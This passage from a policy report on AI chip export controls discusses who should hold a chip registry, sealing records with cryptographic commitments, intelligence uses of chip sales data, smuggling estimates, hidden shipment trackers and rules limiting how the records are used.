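Companies could report to a third party, such as an audit firm or a new nonprofit, instead of to chipmakers or BIS. The third party would keep the full list and answer BIS's questions one at a time. Nvidia would not see which AMD chips its customers had bought, and BIS officials could not browse the list. The third party could also report to Congress how often BIS asked questions and what BIS did with the answers.

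*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a government list of advanced AI models that collects only necessary information. It recommends that governments run the list directly, with little outsourcing. This avoids some practical problems with a private holder, whose staff would not be federal employees and so would not automatically be covered by the Trade Secrets Act. Investigators would also lose time on every request to a private holder. For chips, an independent holder makes most sense if several governments share the registry and none trusts the others to run it.

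### Sealing the records

A company can also use a cryptographic commitment to keep its records private now and prove later what they contained. A mathematical function turns a record and a secret random number into a short code, which the company files. If the company later reveals the record and the number, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the code matches.

Suppose the Portuguese cloud company from the earlier example has four racks. To show the steps, this example uses a simple function that multiplies the first number by 457 and the second by 283, adds the results and keeps the last three digits. Real systems use functions that nobody knows how to reverse.

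| Rack | Chips (hidden) | Secret number | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 418 | 198 |
| 2 | 72 | 905 | 019 |
| 3 | 68 | 267 | 637 |
| 4 | 72 | 732 | 060 |

For rack 3, the calculation is 68 × 457 + 267 × 283 = 106,637, which gives the code 637. The company then combines the codes in pairs with the same function. Racks 1 and 2 give 863, racks 3 and 4 give 089, and combining those gives 578, the only number the company files.

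A month later an inspector picks rack 3. The company reveals that it recorded 68 chips with the secret number 267, and supplies the codes 060 for rack 4 and 863 for racks 1 and 2. The inspector recalculates 637, then 089, then 578, which matches the filing. She now knows that the company recorded 68 chips in rack 3, but nothing about the other racks. She goes to the rack, counts 60 chips and asks about the missing eight.

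The company can't claim that it had written down 60 all along, because 60 chips with the same secret number would give 981 instead of 637. In this toy version it could cheat by trying other secret numbers until one gave 637, but real codes are so long that the search would take longer than the age of the universe. The secret numbers also stop the inspector from working out the chip count by trying every plausible count until one fits the code.

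The method works well for large companies because opening one entry out of 100,000 requires only 17 other codes. It also suits random inspections, since the inspector can choose the entries after the company has filed its code.

But a commitment proves only that the company hasn't changed its records. If the company sealed a false count, an inspector would find out only by opening that entry and visiting the rack. If it left out a rack, she would find out only if she had the chipmaker's shipment list. Two companies could also claim the same rack, and nobody would notice until an inspector opened both entries.

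Sealed records also make chips harder to trace. If a rack turned up in Shanghai, BIS could not search for its serial number and would have to ask each company in turn. It also could not add up a tenant's chips to see whether they exceeded 12 million TPP. A more advanced technique, the zero-knowledge proof, would let the company prove that its four racks hold a total of 284 chips without opening any entry, but the total would be only as reliable as the counts the company entered.

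Commitments are probably best used for information that investigators rarely need, such as tenants' names and the exact location of chips inside a building. The serial number and owner of each chip would have to stay searchable for the registry to help against smuggling.

### One list of the world's AI sites

A complete registry would be an attractive target for hackers. In 2023 Chinese hackers got into the email account of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department would hold the American registry. A thief with the registry could learn which warehouse had just received racks worth about $3.5 million each. A counterfeiter could copy genuine serial numbers onto fake servers like the ones in the Super Micro case.

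The list would help an attacker less in finding the largest sites, because a data center that uses as much electricity as a city already shows up in planning files, grid applications and satellite pictures. It would be more useful for finding the hundreds of smaller sites that look like ordinary warehouses, and for learning which company's chips are in which building.

The Chip Security Act's record would leave out sites inside the United States, such as the one in Ohio. An international registry for an AI treaty would list them, and its members would include governments that might want to attack those sites.

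An attacker might do more damage by changing the registry than by reading it. A smuggler who could mark 500 stolen chips as scrapped would remove them from every future inspection. To help detect such changes, the registry's operator could publish a commitment each evening, which is a single code computed from the whole database. Anyone who kept the old codes could then detect a later change to old entries.

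The operator can reduce the risk of theft by keeping addresses and serial numbers in separate databases and requiring staff from two offices to combine them. It can also delete the addresses of sites that no longer hold chips. These steps would slow searches somewhat, but an investigator tracing one rack needs only a few entries at a time.

### Industry's objections

Chip companies worry that foreign customers will buy elsewhere if their purchases are recorded in an American government database. In comments on BIS's foundry rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) wrote that about 70 percent of the industry's revenue comes from overseas and that export controls were already pushing customers toward suppliers outside the United States. It did not say how many had switched.

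The same comments do not mention confidentiality, even though the foundry rule requires manufacturers to send BIS quarterly reports about their customers' designs. The association focused on technical problems, such as how to count transistors that do nothing. The omission may mean companies trust the existing protection, or only that they had more urgent complaints.

Companies have some reason to trust a government registry with their data. BIS and its predecessors have collected buyers' names and the quantities and values of their purchases for decades, and the courts have let them keep this information secret. Neoclouds also already share sensitive data with Nvidia through Fleet Intelligence, even though Nvidia competes with some of them, so a government registry might worry them less.

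But a registry would reveal more than license applications do, because it would show where all of a company's chips are now. And secrecy laws keep a foreign company's data from its competitors but not from the US government. A French cloud company might trust BIS never to pass its chip count to Amazon and still not want BIS to have it. France could keep the list itself and answer BIS's questions about particular chips, but then BIS would have to trust the French list.

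## What could intelligence agencies do with chip sales records, and at what cost?

A French cloud company that withholds its chip count from BIS may be less worried about BIS than about who else will see it. BIS may share company filings with other federal agencies case by case. Intelligence agencies could use chip sales records to estimate how much computing power another country's AI developers have, identify front companies, help investigators choose which shipments to follow, and get early warning of a large new AI project.

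### Building an estimate from sales records

Suppose analysts want to know how much computing power a Chinese AI developer could use to train its next model. Everything in this example is invented except the TPP of each chip. License files and shipping papers show that the developer received 20,000 H200s, and the analysts think it has installed 90 percent of them. A Malaysian data center has 12,000 B200s, and its license application lists the developer as the tenant for half of them. A server maker's invoices show that a Thai trading company with no data center bought 4,000 B200s in 2025. The analysts think there is an even chance that the developer now has them.

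| Chips | Number | Share counted | TPP per chip | Counted TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200s bought under license | 20,000 | 90% | 15,832 | 285 million |
| B200s rented in Malaysia | 12,000 | 50% | 36,000 | 216 million |
| B200s at the trading company | 4,000 | 50% | 36,000 | 72 million |
| Total | | | | 573 million |

Dividing the total by the H100's TPP gives the equivalent of about 36,000 H100s. The estimate falls to about 32,000 if the Thai chips went elsewhere and rises to about 41,000 if the developer has all of them.

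The analysts can also use the estimate to work out when a model might be finished. At peak speed, 36,000 H100s would take about 32 days to perform 10^26 operations. If the training run achieves a third of peak speed, it will take a little over three months. So if the last chips began running in March, the analysts would not expect a model trained with that much compute before June or July.

The rented chips are the hardest to estimate, because BIS has only just begun to require licenses for rentals. The total also leaves out Huawei's chips.

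License approvals are a poor substitute for delivery records. Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, but Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. Counting approvals as deliveries would have overstated deliveries by a factor of about 22.

### What outsiders can estimate without the records

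Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on the AI industry, estimates chip sales without seeing invoices. According to its *Methodology*, it starts with the revenue Nvidia reports from AI computing, divides it among chip models using executives' comments to investors, and then divides each model's share by that model's estimated price.

This method can be tested against Jensen Huang's disclosure that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, which was about 15 percent too low for Blackwells but only about 2 percent too low for the total. An intelligence agency with Nvidia's full sales records would therefore learn little new about the total.

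Public estimates of chip sales are less certain for chipmakers other than Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates its Nvidia figures as the most certain and its figures for Amazon's own chips as the least, because Amazon discloses less and fewer analysts follow those chips.

Outsiders can also estimate roughly where the computing power is. Using customs records, Epoch AI calculates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including China's own chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025.

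Much less is known about the rest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of the world's AI computing power to "Other" customers, and its figures for China leave out smuggled chips. It also counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, not the tenant. A newer Epoch AI tool, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates use as well as ownership but covers only five leading developers.

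Lists of individual sites are even less complete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled data on more than 500 systems and estimated that they made up 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Federal Reserve staff (2026) charted AI computing power by country and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because only some Chinese systems can be confirmed from outside.

Smuggling makes the biggest difference to estimates for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate draws on two calculations. One starts with indictments and press reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and the other multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each sells. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share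 of smuggling comes to light, and Epoch AI allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

According to the same report, China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Its total could therefore be between about 1.5 million and 2.8 million. Officials deciding how tightly to control exports would want a narrower estimate, which they can't get from public data.

Megaspeed's case shows how records could narrow this range. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips up to November 2025, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it audited the company's sites at the US government's request. The difference, 50,000 chips, is the most that could have gone missing from those imports. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but didn't say how many it found there. If the serial numbers had been in a registry,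 the government could have checked that claim.

### Finding front companies and new projects

Front companies often buy more chips than they could run. According to Grunewald, a Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro smuggling case. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts. An analyst could have spotted the mismatch by comparing a list of sales with a list of data centers, without any secret source.

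Trade statistics can point to a smuggling route even when no single company looks suspicious. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as different product codes or goods passing through a free port, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling. But it gives investigators a reason to check whether Malaysian buyers still have the servers they bought.

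An agency that could see a chipmaker's orders would learn of a 100,000-chip project before the chips were made, which is earlier than public accounts could reveal it. Chipmakers usually record revenue when they deliver to a direct customer, and it can take weeks or months more before a data center is running.

The method fails for projects that don't use American chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Horinger data center runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, so Nvidia's sales records would not have revealed it. This gap is modest for now, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

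### Nvidia's intelligence post

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a new vice president for global intelligence and national security, who reports to the chief executive. Business Today describes a team with government experience that will deal with the intelligence community and assess risks from Nvidia's products, services and customers. The announced duties don't include giving agencies sales records, but a team with both jobs will probably discuss customers with intelligence officials.

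Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang* notes that Huang is still under independent investigation within Nvidia over whether a foreign intelligence service targeted him. The concern is his relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of being a Chinese spy. After consulting senior US officials, Nvidia's board says it is confident that his return as chief executive poses no national security risk. Even so, an agency might hesitate to tell Nvidia's compliance team about a suspect customer if the team's head must brief Huang.

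### Hidden trackers

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they thought might go to China. Two people with direct knowledge said the authorities used the trackers only in selected shipments under investigation, and five others in the supply chain said they knew of trackers in servers from Dell and Super Micro (*US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, reprinted by Nation Thailand, 2025).

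The trackers were usually in the packaging. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. BIS is typically involved in the tracking, and the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations sometimes take part. Reuters couldn't find out how often the agencies had used trackers, who installed them or where along the route they were installed.

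Dell said it was not aware of a government program to put trackers in its shipments. Super Micro said it doesn't disclose its security practices. Nvidia said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," which leaves open whether it knew that someone else did. AMD did not answer. Nusca (2025), in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*, thought the companies were about as likely to have known as not.

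American investigators have used trackers for decades on goods such as aircraft parts. Trackers cover much less than a registry would, because each one follows a single shipment that someone already suspects. Sales records could help agents choose which shipments to track. They would also have been more useful than a tracker in cases where resellers found the device and threw it away.

### Would licensed sales keep China's chips visible?

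Some supporters of selling chips to China argue that licensed sales let Washington see what Chinese companies buy, while a ban drives those companies to smugglers. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes a compromise that would adjust the permitted chip performance over time, with guardrails to preserve "U.S. market presence and visibility".

Sales of the weaker H20 are the best evidence for this view. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth, about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before Washington banned the chip in April 2025. Analysts could estimate these legal sales from Nvidia's accounts, but they could not use the accounts to count the chips smuggled in during the ban, which were worth at least $1 billion. Black-market demand seemed to fall when Washington first lifted the ban.

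Licensed H200 sales leave better records than H20 sales did. According to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*, each chip must pass through the United States on its way to China, so officials can count arrivals and departures. Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global* reports that White House officials also see licenses as a way to control the number of chips sold.

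Sales records would show Washington only the chips that the United States sold to China, and those sales would add to China's computing power. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* estimates that exporting 700,000 to 900,000 H200s, the range between Nvidia's stock and the legal cap, would roughly triple the computing power that Chinese companies could otherwise add. That would be a large increase to accept if the government's only goal were to learn how much computing power China had.

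It would also lose track of the chips soon after delivery, because BIS does so few checks in China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that the switch to case-by-case licenses immediately raised questions about whether officials could enforce the terms.

Washington has learned very little from licensing so far. Two months after President Trump allowed H200 sales to China, a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May about ten companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, had approval, but Beijing's security concerns and the export rules were holding up shipments, TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reports. By Grunewald's figures, Megaspeed alone bought more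 than three times as many Nvidia chips, for data centers that China could use from abroad, as mainland China has received under the new licenses.

Supporters also argue that, over the longer term, bans could shift more of China's computing power to chips from factories whose output Washington can't count. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) contends that bans push China to develop its own chips faster. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* argues instead that Beijing will back its own chipmakers whatever Washington does, because it knows Washington could cut off supplies at any time. Beijing has discouraged purchases even when Washington allowed them, which supports this view.

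The visibility argument is therefore reasonable for weaker chips that Chinese companies want to buy. It is a poor reason to sell stronger ones, because buyers could still smuggle or rent more chips that never appear in the license files.

### The H20 dispute

China's government showed how it may respond to chip tracking on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors (hidden ways into a device) in the H20, about two weeks after Washington allowed sales of the chip to resume. According to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the regulator said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown. It also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for location tracking, apparently meaning the Chip Security Act.

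An Nvidia spokesperson said its chips had no back doors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). The bill had not moved since its introduction in May, and the regulator cited statements by American experts rather than a feature it had found in an H20.

Beijing told Chinese technology companies to stop buying the H20 in August, and later extended the ban to another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. It is unclear how much these bans had to do with tracking. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unsure if China would buy its H200 chips* attributes the August order to remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about making China "addicted" to American chips, and Beijing also wanted to help its own chipmakers. But even before any tracking requirement existed, a proposal in Congress gave the regulator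 a public reason to act.

### What foreign buyers might do

Other countries could have similar worries. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that chipmakers in Europe and Israel could present themselves as neutral alternatives to American suppliers. It compares the Chip Security Act with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency backed in the 1990s. The government would have held keys to messages encrypted with it, and foreign firms advertised products without that feature. CSIS also notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying American F-35 fighter jets, partly over concerns about American control through the software.

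Neither the Clipper chip nor the F-35 is a close comparison. Clipper would have let officials read private messages, whereas a location check shows only roughly where a chip is, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues. The F-35 buyers also complained about cost. A German company that wants 50,000 fast AI chips next year has few other suppliers while Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's. The risk of buyers switching will grow as other suppliers catch up, so CSIS probably has the trend right but expects it too soon.

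The Action Fund adds that verification could increase exports, because Washington could approve sales to risky regions that it would otherwise block. That is plausible for Malaysia, which now needs licenses, but less persuasive for Germany, which can already buy without them.

Chipmakers' staff may also lose customers' trust. Nvidia's announcement said its new team would "engage" the intelligence community. *Nvidia to create national security division that works with US intelligence*, a report from the Russian state news agency TASS, changed this to a department that works "in concert with US intelligence". A customer that believes the TASS version may not want to let an Nvidia inspector into its server room.

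### Spying and international agreements

Intelligence use would do the most damage to a registry for an AI treaty, because rival governments have to trust it. The UN weapons inspections in Iraq show the risk. After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN commission searched the country for banned weapons, and Iraq repeatedly accused its inspectors of spying. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's monitoring system to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, which made the accusation much harder to dismiss as an excuse. The inspectors had already left Iraq by then, and Iraq did not let UN weapons inspectors back in until late 2002.

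China could raise the same objection to a chip registry based on BIS's files. If American agencies had used those files to plan sanctions or sabotage, Beijing would have little reason to list its own data centers in the registry.

### Limiting the use of the records

| Remedy | What it would prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on purpose | Use of enforcement data for unrelated spying | Congress can change the law, and breaches may stay secret |
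| Warrants | Searches without specific suspicion | Offer little protection to foreigners abroad |
| Separate custody | Browsing by intelligence officials | The holder may hide or overlook diversion |
| Published rules on sharing | Disputes over who gets which data | Outsiders must trust that officials follow them |

A legal limit on how the registry is used would let officials enforce export controls with it but not, for example, help an American company win a contract. Congress could add this limit to the Chip Security Act in one sentence. But such limits can fail under pressure. Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records in 1942, and the next year the Census Bureau gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C. A limit would work better if companies could sue over violations and an inspector general audited searches of the database.

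A warrant requirement suits shipment trackers better than sales registries. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* argues that authorities need a warrant or the company's consent to track a shipment, citing the Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *United States v. Jones*. The Court held that attaching a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracking it was a search, but did not settle whether every such search needs a warrant. A judge could easily review a warrant request for one suspicious crate bound for Malaysia. But estimating China's total computing power requires data on every buyer, most of whom nobody suspects, so a warrant requirement would effectively prevent it.

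Separate custody keeps the detailed records away from the agencies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that under the Chip Security Act, companies would receive the location data and report only credible evidence of diversion to the government. This would reassure customers who fear surveillance, but chipmakers would decide whether to report, and the Megaspeed case exposed their conflict of interest. An independent holder would have less reason to ignore signs of diversion, though an agency could still hack it or get a court order for its files.

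Published rules on sharing seem the most practical remedy for an American registry. Commerce could give intelligence agencies quarterly totals of TPP by country, release a company's name only if an agency gave a written reason, and publish how many names it had released. The totals would support the kind of estimate that Epoch AI already publishes, so there is little reason to keep their existence secret. Agencies could not search every company's purchases for new patterns, but BIS analysts could do that and pass on what they found.

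An international registry would need a stricter rule. The body that replaced the UN commission in Iraq hired its inspectors as UN employees instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give any in return. A chip registry set up under a treaty could copy both rules. An American agency could then tip off the inspectors about a suspicious warehouse in Shenzhen, but it would learn what they found only when every other member did.
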